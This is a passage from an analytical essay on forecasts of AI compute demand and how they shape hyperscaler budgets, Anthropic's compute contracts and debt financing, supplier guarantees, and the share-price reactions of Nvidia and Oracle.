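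The errors were more consistent in direction than in size. OpenAI's trend and AI 2027 were both too high for the largest training run, while company plans and the superforecasters' estimates were both too low for spending. Using the growth of training runs to estimate growth in chip demand would have given too high a figure before 2020 and too low a figure in 2025, when the largest run hardly grew and chip sales more than doubled.

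### Few cases, uncertain outcomes

The table's 14 rows come from only eight forecasters, who aren't independent of one another. Lohn and Musser's calculation starts from OpenAI's trend, and AI 2027 takes its rate of chip improvement from Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimated most of the outcomes, including the outcome for its own projection. It thanks Romeo Dean, who wrote AI 2027's compute forecast, for comments on the newsletter that gives the 16 million figure. None of this suggests that anyone adjusted the numbers, but a shared mistake in counting chips could make a forecast and its outcome agree even though both were wrong.

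The outcomes for training runs are the least certain, because they are outside estimates and cover only known runs. If a developer secretly finished a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2026, AI 2027's forecast was exactly right. A secret run couldn't have matched OpenAI's 2018 trend, because the trend's 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have required running all 16 million H100e then in operation at 40% of their peak for about three years.

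These are also the forecasts that people remember, so they probably aren't a fair sample. Some accurate forecasts may have been forgotten, and many bad ones surely have been. Almost every outcome in the table also comes from a period of rising investment, which makes low forecasts of spending look bad. The same caution would have looked wise if the boom had ended in 2024. The past errors are therefore a poor reason to add 20% to every current forecast.

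Forecasts can also change what companies build. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that much larger training runs were possible if the incentive was there, and two years later it trained GPT-3. A cloud owner orders more chips if it expects demand to double, and those chips then count towards the stock that somebody else has forecast. Predictions can also prevent a shortage if suppliers expand in response. The influence is direct for annual budgets, because analysts base their estimates on the companies' plans and the companies know what investors expect. If a forecast of $770 billion comes true, the forecaster may have understood demand for AI, or the companies may only have done what they had said they would.

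## How forecasts become budgets, contracts and debt

Forecasts of AI spending in 2027 range from just over $1 trillion to $2.4 trillion, mostly because forecasters count different buyers. In the table below, TrendForce's figures come from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and S&P Global's come from *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026). ANI reported UBS's October forecast, and Business Standard reported Gartner's.

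| Forecaster | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, June | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | $770 billion | over $1 trillion |
| UBS, October | major technology companies | over $600 billion | over $1 trillion |
| S&P Global, August | Epoch AI's five and SpaceX | | over $1.3 trillion |
| UBS, November | AI worldwide | about $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| JPMorgan | AI builders | | nearly double 2026 |
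| TrendForce | Epoch AI's five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
| Gartner, November | all AI infrastructure | $1.56 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

SpaceX alone may explain the gap between S&P Global's and Epoch AI's figures. It plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. If S&P's analysts used a similar amount for SpaceX, their total for the other five companies is about $1 trillion.

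TrendForce is more optimistic than that. The five American companies' own plans for 2026 add up to between $810 billion and $835 billion, which leaves $120–150 billion for the four Chinese ones. If the Chinese share stays the same, TrendForce expects the American five to spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027. Gartner counts every buyer, including neoclouds, and servers make up $957 billion of its 2027 total. (That this equals TrendForce's figure for 2026 is a coincidence.)

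UBS's November forecast is $400 billion higher than the one it made a month earlier, probably because it covers more companies, since the figure for 2026 rose by about as much. The November forecast also implies slower growth, 40% instead of about 67%.

Growth rates depend less than totals do on which companies a forecaster includes. UBS forecasts growth of 40%, Gartner 53%, TrendForce 60% and JPMorgan nearly 100%. The four largest American spenders plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, so applying these rates to them gives between $1 trillion and almost $1.5 trillion, a gap of over $400 billion. Part of any increase will only cover higher memory prices.

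### Budgets and the cash to pay for them

Each hyperscaler bases its capital budget on its own demand forecast, tells investors the total, and revises it during the year. The guidance for the first four companies below comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and Oracle's comes from IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending.

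| Company | 2026 spending, January guidance | 2026 spending, October guidance | Free cash flow turns negative, on Epoch AI's June trends | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
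| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | third quarter of 2028 | $18.6 billion |
| Oracle | | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) | before June 2026 | about −$6 billion (by subtraction) |

Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October only because other companies delivered capacity late. Neither Amazon nor Alphabet has given a figure for 2027. Alphabet expects its spending to rise "significantly" again, and Amazon expects much the same, according to Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

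Analysts have mostly followed these budgets. Their consensus for 2026 spending rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026), and by then the companies' guidance had reached that level. Agreement between analysts and companies is therefore weak evidence that either has judged demand correctly.

The four largest spent over $515 billion in the first nine months. The midpoint of their guidance implies about $215 billion for the fourth quarter, slightly more than the $210 billion they spent in the third. Spending would then have to grow 7% a quarter for the 2027 total to be 40% above 2026, 13% for it to be 60% above, and 22% for it to double. Spending grew 22% in the third quarter, and JPMorgan's forecast requires that pace in every quarter of 2027.

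In June, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Capital spending had been growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date, or adjusting for the season, could move the crossover by a quarter or so.

The five companies' capital spending overtook their operating cash flow on schedule. In their most recent quarter, they spent $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports a deficit of $14 billion for the first nine months, the first in data going back to 2011. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter.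 That may be right for the quarter alone, but the two deficits imply that the companies still had a surplus of about $18 billion for the first half.

Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative by the third quarter, at least two quarters earlier than forecast, and Meta's turned negative a year earlier than forecast. A $5.2 billion European fine contributed to Alphabet's deficit but doesn't explain all of it. Operating cash flow grew 29%, faster than the trend, but capital spending doubled.

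The five companies cut share buybacks first, to $13.6 billion in nine months from $81.8 billion a year earlier. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter alone, while Alphabet raised $29 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of shares.

These companies are still very profitable, but if they borrow to build, they need lenders to share their view of demand for AI compute. UBS reports that demand for the companies' bonds has weakened and that investors expect free cash flow to turn positive in 2028. S&P Global's analysts don't expect that until 2029. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers thought at least one hyperscaler would announce a spending cut within six months.

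### Ordering before the customers arrive

AI developers face a harder version of this decision because their revenue can grow several-fold before the compute they order arrives. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus (S-1) describes compute it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that a developer that orders too little compute loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said that Anthropic plans around a slow-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he added that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors. He had the impression that some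 of them "have not written down the spreadsheet", as taekim quotes him in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

In a very small version of that spreadsheet, a developer might have $10 billion of revenue this year and want to spend 60% of next year's revenue on compute, about the share Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026. If it expects revenue to grow tenfold, it orders $60 billion of compute. If it expects fivefold growth, it orders $30 billion and can then serve only $50 billion of demand.

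| Developer orders for | Demand grows | Revenue | Compute bill | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 10x | $100 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| 10x | 5x | $50 billion | $60 billion | −$10 billion |
| 5x | 10x | $50 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| 5x | 5x | $50 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |

If demand grows only fivefold, the larger order leaves the developer $30 billion worse off than the smaller one would have. If demand grows tenfold, the smaller order costs it $20 billion. Let $p$ be the chance of tenfold growth and $c$ the share of revenue that goes to compute when the order is right. The larger order then gives the better average result if

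$$p(1-c) > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{or simply}\quad p > c$$

Here the developer should order for tenfold growth only if it thinks the chance is above 60%. If there is a range of possible outcomes instead of two, by the same reasoning it should order for the 40th percentile of demand.

Amodei's 10th percentile is much more cautious than that. One good reason for caution is that a developer that goes bankrupt can't offset a bad year with later good ones. Long contracts add to the danger because a mistake in one year leaves the developer with bills for the next five or ten.

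Developers also have reasons to commit to more chips. At fivefold annual growth, revenue doubles in about five months, so a developer in the second row would need all its chips less than half a year later than planned, and would only have to survive until then. The table leaves out the risk that customers who leave during a shortage won't come back.

The calculation also changes if research compute is separated from the compute used to serve customers. Serving customers cost Anthropic 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. With $c$ at 15%, the best order under the rule covers the 85th percentile of customer demand, so running short is more expensive than ordering too much. Most of the risk of ordering too much comes from research compute, which brings in no revenue at first.

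A developer that ordered too little compute can also move chips from research to serving customers. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in that half-year. If the developer in the third row started from the same split, it could meet all the demand by doubling that share, but it would have over a third less compute for research. It would keep its customers this year, but its model might be worse next year as a result.

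### OpenAI's early orders and Anthropic's late ones

OpenAI took the bigger risk. In an April 2026 memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", it compared its compute capacity with its estimates of Anthropic's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Power, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Power, end of 2026 | | 3–4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Power, end of 2027 | low double-digit GW (plan) | 7–8 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |
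| Power, 2030 | 30 GW (plan) | |
| Compute spending, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Compute spending, 2026 | about $50 billion (plan) | about $19 billion in nine months |
| Growth in compute spending | 3x a year | 4x a year |

The memo was a sales pitch, but Epoch AI's analysts also concluded that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI told investors it had identified over 8 GW of the 30 GW it wants by 2030, and taekim reports that OpenAI could see where another 14 GW would come from.

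Investors had been rewarding restraint in spending. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had a reputation for discipline. The same month, Anthropic (2026) announced a large order of Google's TPU chips as part of its "disciplined approach". But that capacity, about 3.5 GW according to Quartz (2026), only starts to arrive in 2027, and Anthropic's customers were already running into usage limits.

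In May, Anthropic rented chips that SpaceX had already installed. The first contract cost $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, further agreements had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion. After full delivery, expected in December, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than half of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

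Few forecasts would have prepared Anthropic for 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew 4.7x in 2025 and then at an annual rate of 7.5x until August 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). Even a developer that expected 2025's growth rate to continue would have ordered too little compute.

Anthropic's caution may not have been a mistake. In the first half of 2026, it spent 3.8 times as much on compute as a year earlier and brought in 14 times as much revenue. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But a chip shortage inflates this ratio, because a developer that has to turn customers away keeps every chip busy. Anthropic writes in its S-1 that demand has consistently exceeded its compute, and that the short-term capacity it buys to fill the gap usually costs more per unit.

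The ratio has since started to fall. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter (UA.News, *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*) to nearly $10 billion in the third. Epoch AI points out that this is close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Compute spending grew about 75% in one quarter while revenue grew 45%, and each dollar of compute brought in about $1.70 of revenue.

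In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slower revenue growth in that quarter mostly to weaker models and stronger competition rather than to late compute orders. Ordering late seems to have made Anthropic pay higher rents and annoyed its customers, but the company has still nearly caught up with OpenAI's revenue.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, not counting equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. Its annualised revenue rose by about the same factor between December and May, from $9 billion to over $47 billion. Its orders seem to have followed its latest sales more closely than any long-range forecast. Tom's Hardware compiled the main contracts from the S-1:

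| Partner | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | five-year leases | only after a default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 | only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaks the contract |
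| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | in a few cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | partly, if Lambda misses deadlines |
| AMD | over $20 billion expected | first capacity in 2027 | only if AMD breaks the contract |
| Google and others, further TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | delivery in 2028–2031 | not stated |

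These add up to about $800 billion. An amended filing in November put all of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Other published totals are as low as $475 billion, mainly because some leave out equipment leases. Reuters found that Anthropic had to pay about 80% of an earlier, smaller total whether or not it used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

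Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that contracts for future services were worth about $10.8 billion in June, and that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has started offering lower prices to companies that commit to minimum spending for several years. These commitments pass part of the risk to customers, who then have to forecast their own use of AI.

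Anthropic's compute bills come due gradually. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. To keep compute at 60% of revenue, it needs about $118 billion of revenue in that year, or growth of roughly 24% a quarter, about half the rate of its disappointing third quarter. It also has $131 billion in hand, according to thezvi, so it could pay that year's bills even with no revenue. The following years are harder, because the filing implies bills averaging about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030.

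### The debt behind one gigawatt

Part of the amount on the Broadcom line in the table goes toward paying for a loan. Anthropic wanted more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs, and according to Epoch AI, $34.5 billion of debt paid for them. Anthropic didn't have to buy the chips or borrow the money itself.

Anthropic first agreed to lease the chips for five years. AI XPV Platform, a separate company that exists only for this deal, borrows the $34.5 billion from investors, buys the racks of chips as they arrive, and leases them to Anthropic. Funds managed by Apollo, an investment firm, lead the lenders, who also include Blackstone and several banks. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loan. The lenders expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

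One company holds the racks, the lease and the debt, so lenders know exactly what they can claim if Anthropic stops paying. If that happens, Broadcom, which makes the chips for Google, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Money from a sale goes first to the two senior groups, or tranches, of debt, A1 and A2. Broadcom covers whatever they are still owed, reportedly up to $29 billion. The junior tranche, B, gets only what is left and has no promise from Broadcom.

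The last three columns below show who loses if Anthropic defaults after the lenders have paid out everything and before it has repaid anything.

| | Amount | Interest rate | Loss if racks sell for $32 billion | Loss if they sell for $17 billion | Loss if they are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 point | none | none | $1 billion, shared with A2 |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | none | none | $1 billion, shared with A1 |
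| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | $2.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Broadcom | guarantee of up to $29 billion | | none | $13 billion | $29 billion |

Lenders in A1 and A2 mainly need to judge whether Broadcom can pay, and barely need a view on demand for AI. The B lenders are relying on Anthropic and on the resale value of TPUs, and they charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2. Part of that difference compensates them for being repaid last, so the full difference is an upper limit on what the guarantee saves. On $24 billion, the saving is at most $660 million a year, which is small next to a compute bill of nearly $40 billion. The guarantee may have a bigger effect on how much investors will lend, since only $4.5 billion came from lenders without it.

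Project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centres for the chips. Fluidstack, a neocloud, will rent the data centres and pass them on to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. Lenders there still charge 7.75% interest, perhaps because the developer could finish late and Google's promise is limited. Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner runs for at least ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the TPUs, so someone will have to fill the building with new chips halfway through.

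### Who loses if demand falls short

If Anthropic's sales stalled in 2027, it would probably cancel the SpaceX contracts first, since most of the others don't allow it to leave. SpaceX would lose $37 billion in annual rent in the same year it plans to spend $278 billion. The 90-day exit makes expensive chips much safer for Anthropic to rent, because it can stop paying if demand disappears, but it shifts that risk to SpaceX.

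Anthropic's shareholders would lose money next, as the company spent its cash on capacity it couldn't fill. If the cash ran out, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose contracted revenue and part of the value of their investments in Anthropic at the same time. The B lenders and Broadcom would then lose money on the TPU racks.

The outcomes in the bottom rows of the loan table are more likely than they look. If Anthropic defaulted, the cause would probably be a general fall in demand for AI, which would also lower the resale price of TPUs. Broadcom would then face the largest claims on its guarantee just as its own chip sales collapsed. A lender with ten such loans, all backed by Broadcom, would be less diversified than it appeared.

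Oracle is exposed in a similar way. It has $664 billion of contracted future revenue and builds data centres for OpenAI and Meta. It plans to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares to help pay for construction. If a large customer couldn't honour its contract, Oracle would still have the data centres and the debt. Contracted revenue is only evidence that the customer expected demand when it signed, though investors often treat it as evidence that the demand is real.

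### Suppliers who finance their customers

Broadcom's guarantee is one of many cases in which a company supports its own customer with money or credit. Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to inter.capital. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a similar deal, in which Microsoft and Nvidia together promised Anthropic up to $15 billion and Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud. According to Forkast, AMD is investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic and supplying it with 2 GW of chips, and a second TPU loan, for $36 billion and structured like the first, is being prepared. Even Meta plans to sell $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

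This can make a forecast of chip sales partly self-fulfilling. If Broadcom guarantees a customer's debt, the customer can borrow more cheaply and buy more chips, which brings Broadcom closer to its forecast of $230 billion in AI-chip revenue for fiscal 2028. Those sales then become part of the trend that later forecasters extrapolate and lenders rely on. Broadcom books the revenue early and pays on the guarantee only if the customer later defaults.

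Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the first TPU loan as the start of a platform for more than 20 GW of chips through 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If every gigawatt required as much debt as the first loan, with the same share guaranteed, loans would total about $690 billion and guarantees about $580 billion. The real exposure would be lower, because Anthropic's first deal covered somewhat more than 1 GW and guarantees shrink as borrowers repay. But Broadcom would still be guaranteeing an amount equal to more than two years of its forecast AI revenue, and lenders might stop treating its guarantees as safe.

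There is good evidence that suppliers' money hasn't created most of the demand so far. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so paying customers have covered nearly all of its costs. Some of those customers are AI start-ups funded by investors, but large companies with their own profits probably spend more.

Suppliers' finance can therefore do much more to make a forecast of chips installed in 2027 come true than a forecast of how much customers will pay to use them, because meeting the installation forecast only requires somebody to lend the money and take delivery. Only 8% of Anthropic's obligations fall due by September 2027, so if lenders have overestimated demand, chip makers could meet their 2027 sales forecasts well before the losses appear.

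## How compute forecasts enter company valuations

Share prices move within hours when investors revise their forecasts of compute demand, while losses on AI debt may take years to appear. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and for AI companies most of those profits are far in the future. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) argues that the values of the largest technology companies increasingly reflect hopes for long-run AI income as well as current earnings.

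### From chips sold to a share price

In theory, a company is worth the sum of its future profits, with later ones counting for less:

$$V = \sum_t \frac{\pi_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the profit in year $t$ and $r$ is the annual return investors require. A chip maker's profit is the number of chips it sells times their price times its margin, so a forecast of compute demand goes almost directly into the formula.

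As a shortcut, analysts usually estimate profit in a single future year and multiply it by the number of years' profit that investors will pay for (the multiple). Suppose a chip supplier has sales of $100 billion in 2026. By 2028, sales would reach $256 billion if they grew 60% a year, or $169 billion if they grew 30% a year. With the same margin and multiple, the supplier would be worth about 1.5 times as much at the higher growth rate.

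The margin and the multiple rarely stay the same, though. A supplier can charge more when chips are scarce, and investors usually pay a higher multiple for a company that is growing fast. With some plausible numbers, the gap widens to 2.4 times:

| | 60% growth | 30% growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2028 | $256 billion | $169 billion | 1.5 |
| Profit margin | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Profit in 2028 | $128 billion | $68 billion | 1.9 |
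| Multiple | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Value | $3.2 trillion | $1.35 trillion | 2.4 |

The multiple depends on a forecast of long-run growth. If a company pays out all its profits and they grow at a steady rate $g$ from 2028 onwards, the multiple is $1/(r-g)$, where $r$ is the required return. With a required return of 10%, long-run growth of 6% gives a multiple of 25, and growth of 4% gives about 17. Cutting growth after 2028 by two percentage points therefore lowers the value by a third, about as much as halving growth in 2027 and 2028 does. Investors are also paying for growth that a compute forecast ending in 2027 doesn't cover.

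Delayed sales reduce a company's value less than lost sales do. If every future profit arrived a year late, the company would lose only 9% of its value at the same 10% required return.

Cloud owners are harder to value because they must buy chips before they can rent them out. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that they build partly to avoid losing customers, which can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little. Epoch AI's gigawatt site, for example, has to earn about $9.4 billion a year if its chips last five years. Each additional site like this would make the owner's shareholders richer if it brought in $15 billion a year, but poorer if it brought in $8 billion. Nvidia's shareholders would benefit from the chip orders in either case.

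### DeepSeek and Nvidia

The best-known case of compute news moving a share price began on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in maths and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares this episode with a similar one in 2026.

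Investors took a week to react. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day. The company lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

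The news seemed to change the number of chips needed to produce a given amount of AI. In the example above, if the margin and multiple stay the same, a 17% cut in value means that sales grow 46% a year instead of 60%. Nvidia's revenue actually grew faster than either rate, from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Use of AI models also grew. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out, 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026.

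People who sold on 27 January because they expected chip sales to suffer were wrong, at least over the next year and a half. Even after a steep fall in November 2026, Nvidia was worth $4.4 trillion, about 50% more than at the close on 27 January. But the sellers weren't necessarily foolish. If they had seen a one-in-four chance that Nvidia would earn only a third of the expected profit, a 17% fall would have been about right, and the good outcome doesn't prove that there was no such risk. Nor does it prove that R1 increased demand for chips, since Nvidia's sales might have grown just as fast without it.

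The second episode makes it more likely that investors in January 2025 were reacting to news about compute. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, which was also close to the best American models but cost $15 per million output tokens. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5% in both episodes. Nvidia fell only 4.6% in the second, while two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, Z.ai and MiniMax, fell 35% and 17%. Investors seem to have treated R1 as news about how many chips AI needs and K3 as news about competition. Taboga does not claim that either model caused the falls. Both falls came during an earnings season, and K3's release also coincided with an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

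### Oracle's contracts

A cloud company's contract backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations, is the revenue it expects from signed contracts it has not yet fulfilled. In September 2025, Oracle reported that its backlog had jumped from $138 billion to $455 billion in three months. It also forecast that annual revenue from cloud infrastructure would grow from $18 billion to $144 billion in four years. Its shares rose 36% the next day, to about $328.

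OpenAI accounted for most of the new backlog, having promised to buy about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years. The jump in the share price added around $240 billion to Oracle's value, or about 75 cents for every dollar of new contracts. Oracle would have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of those dollars, so the contracts alone could hardly justify the rise, and investors must have expected many more contracts to follow.

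Oracle did win more contracts. In June 2026, it reported record earnings per share and a backlog of nearly $640 billion, but its shares dropped almost 10% after hours, according to TradingPedia's *Oracle’s Selloff Masks a Deep Pipeline of AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Free cash flow had turned negative as Oracle built data centres to fulfil the contracts. By late June, the company was worth $530 billion, less than its backlog, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Dips Overnight*.

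Oracle's shares fell another 9.4% on 4 December, to $97.52. According to *Neues Jahrestief*, an article on a German investment site, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was almost 20% short of its internal revenue target for the fourth quarter. Oracle's backlog was then $664 billion, 46% higher than the figure it announced in September 2025, but its shares were 70% below their price after that announcement and 60% below their price before it.

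Investors were right in 2025 to expect large orders, but too optimistic about how much profit Oracle would make from them and how reliably OpenAI could pay. Some of the fall in Oracle's share price had other causes, including a general decline in technology shares in late 2026. Oracle could still reach $144 billion of revenue, in which case today's price will look too low.

### Why a backlog is worth less than its total

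Oracle isn't the only company that depends on OpenAI. An unofficial estimate of how much of the largest backlogs comes from the two leading developers circulated on X in the autumn. *Oracle Aktie fällt unter 100 Dollar* (2026) reports the figures:

| Cloud owner | Backlog | OpenAI's share | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 41% | 4% |
| Oracle | $664 billion | 51% | none listed |
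| Amazon | $578 billion | 29% | 17% |
| Google | $561 billion | none | 36% |

The percentages are rough because the companies don't publish this breakdown, although the ratings agency S&P reached a similar figure for Oracle. If the percentages are right, two customers account for about 45% of $2.5 trillion.

Suppose a cloud owner has contracts worth $100 billion over five years and must commit $80 billion at the start to fulfil them. If every customer pays, it makes $20 billion. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that a customer fails after two years, when $60 billion of the contracts' value is still to be paid.

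If one customer holds all the contracts, its failure puts a huge amount of capacity on the market, probably during a slump. If the owner can rent it out again for only 30% of the old price, it collects $18 billion instead of $60 billion and loses $22 billion overall. Its average result is then

$$0.75 \times 20 + 0.25 \times (-22) = \$9.5\ \text{billion}$$

If ten unrelated customers hold the contracts instead, each with the same 25% risk, two or three will probably fail. Each failure frees less capacity, so the owner might rent it out again at 80% of the old price, losing $1.2 billion per failure. Its average profit is then $17 billion. Both backlogs total $100 billion, but the one spread across ten customers is worth almost twice as much, even before accounting for the risk that a large loss could bankrupt the owner.

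A single large customer can also demand better terms, because the owner depends on its business. Some contracts let the customer leave on short notice. Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX was worth up to $45 billion, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, but once the 90-day exit clause applies, SpaceX can count on only three months of rent, or $3.75 billion.

### Three shocks in the autumn of 2026

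On the morning of Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, Nvidia's shares were down more than 3% and an index of semiconductor companies was down almost 6% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). Among the chip makers' customers, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were up between 1.4% and 2%, while Amazon was down 1.6%. The analyst Gil Luria explained that if progress slowed, cloud owners could stop building, keep renting out what they had and collect more cash, while Nvidia would lose orders.

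Oil prices and bond yields were also rising that day, which would normally hurt all these companies, so the split suggests that investors were thinking about compute. But Luria doubted that developers would slow down without an agreement binding all of them. Other investors seem to have come to agree with him, because Nvidia's shares closed at a record on 6 October. The cloud companies did not cut their spending plans when they updated them later that month.

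A second shock came on 5 November, after Democrats did well in the midterm elections. Investors feared that some of the new governors and members of Congress would restrict data-centre construction. Financial Express' *Chip stocks get hammered* reported that the semiconductor index fell nearly 11% at one point, and the neoclouds Nebius and CoreWeave fell about 13% and 9%. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025* (2026) put Nvidia's loss at 7.6%, though nobody had reported a customer cancelling an order. At a required return of 10%, a 7.6% fall is equivalent to delaying all of Nvidia's future profits by about ten months. It will take much of 2027 to find out whether the fall was reasonable, because the winners don't take office until January.

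The largest share-price move of the season came on 23 November, when Nvidia rose 31% as the board brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock falls another 5% as AMD, Broadcom and Micron shares slide* reported that the shares fell 6% and 5% on the next two days. The rise had little to do with compute, so using Nvidia's share price to measure expected chip demand would have wrongly suggested that demand had grown by almost a third over a weekend.

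Economists try to separate such causes with event studies, which compare a share's return with the return it would normally have had given the wider market's move that day. IBTimes Australia gives Nvidia's beta as 2.247, meaning that its shares typically move about 2.2% when the market moves 1%. That allows a crude version:

| Event | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Nvidia's expected move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
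| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | −17.0% | −1.5% | −3.4% | −13.6 points |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | −4.6% | −1.5% | −3.4% | −1.2 points |
| Midterm elections, November 2026 | −7.6% | −2.4% | −5.4% | −2.2 points |

Nvidia's shares fell unusually far only after DeepSeek's release. The other two falls were close to what its shares would usually do on a bad day for the market. This comparison probably understates the effect of the elections, because Nvidia and other AI companies are such a large part of the index that bad news about AI also lowers the market. It also applies a beta from 2026 to an event in 2025, which is an approximation.

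*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies the method properly to a related question. It compares companies whose shares closely follow AI shares with companies whose shares don't, around the dates when leading developers released new models. The AI-exposed companies had higher returns overall, especially around releases, but earned much of the extra return gradually in ordinary weeks. If investors respond to evidence about compute in the same gradual way, studying only the most dramatic days will miss much of its effect.

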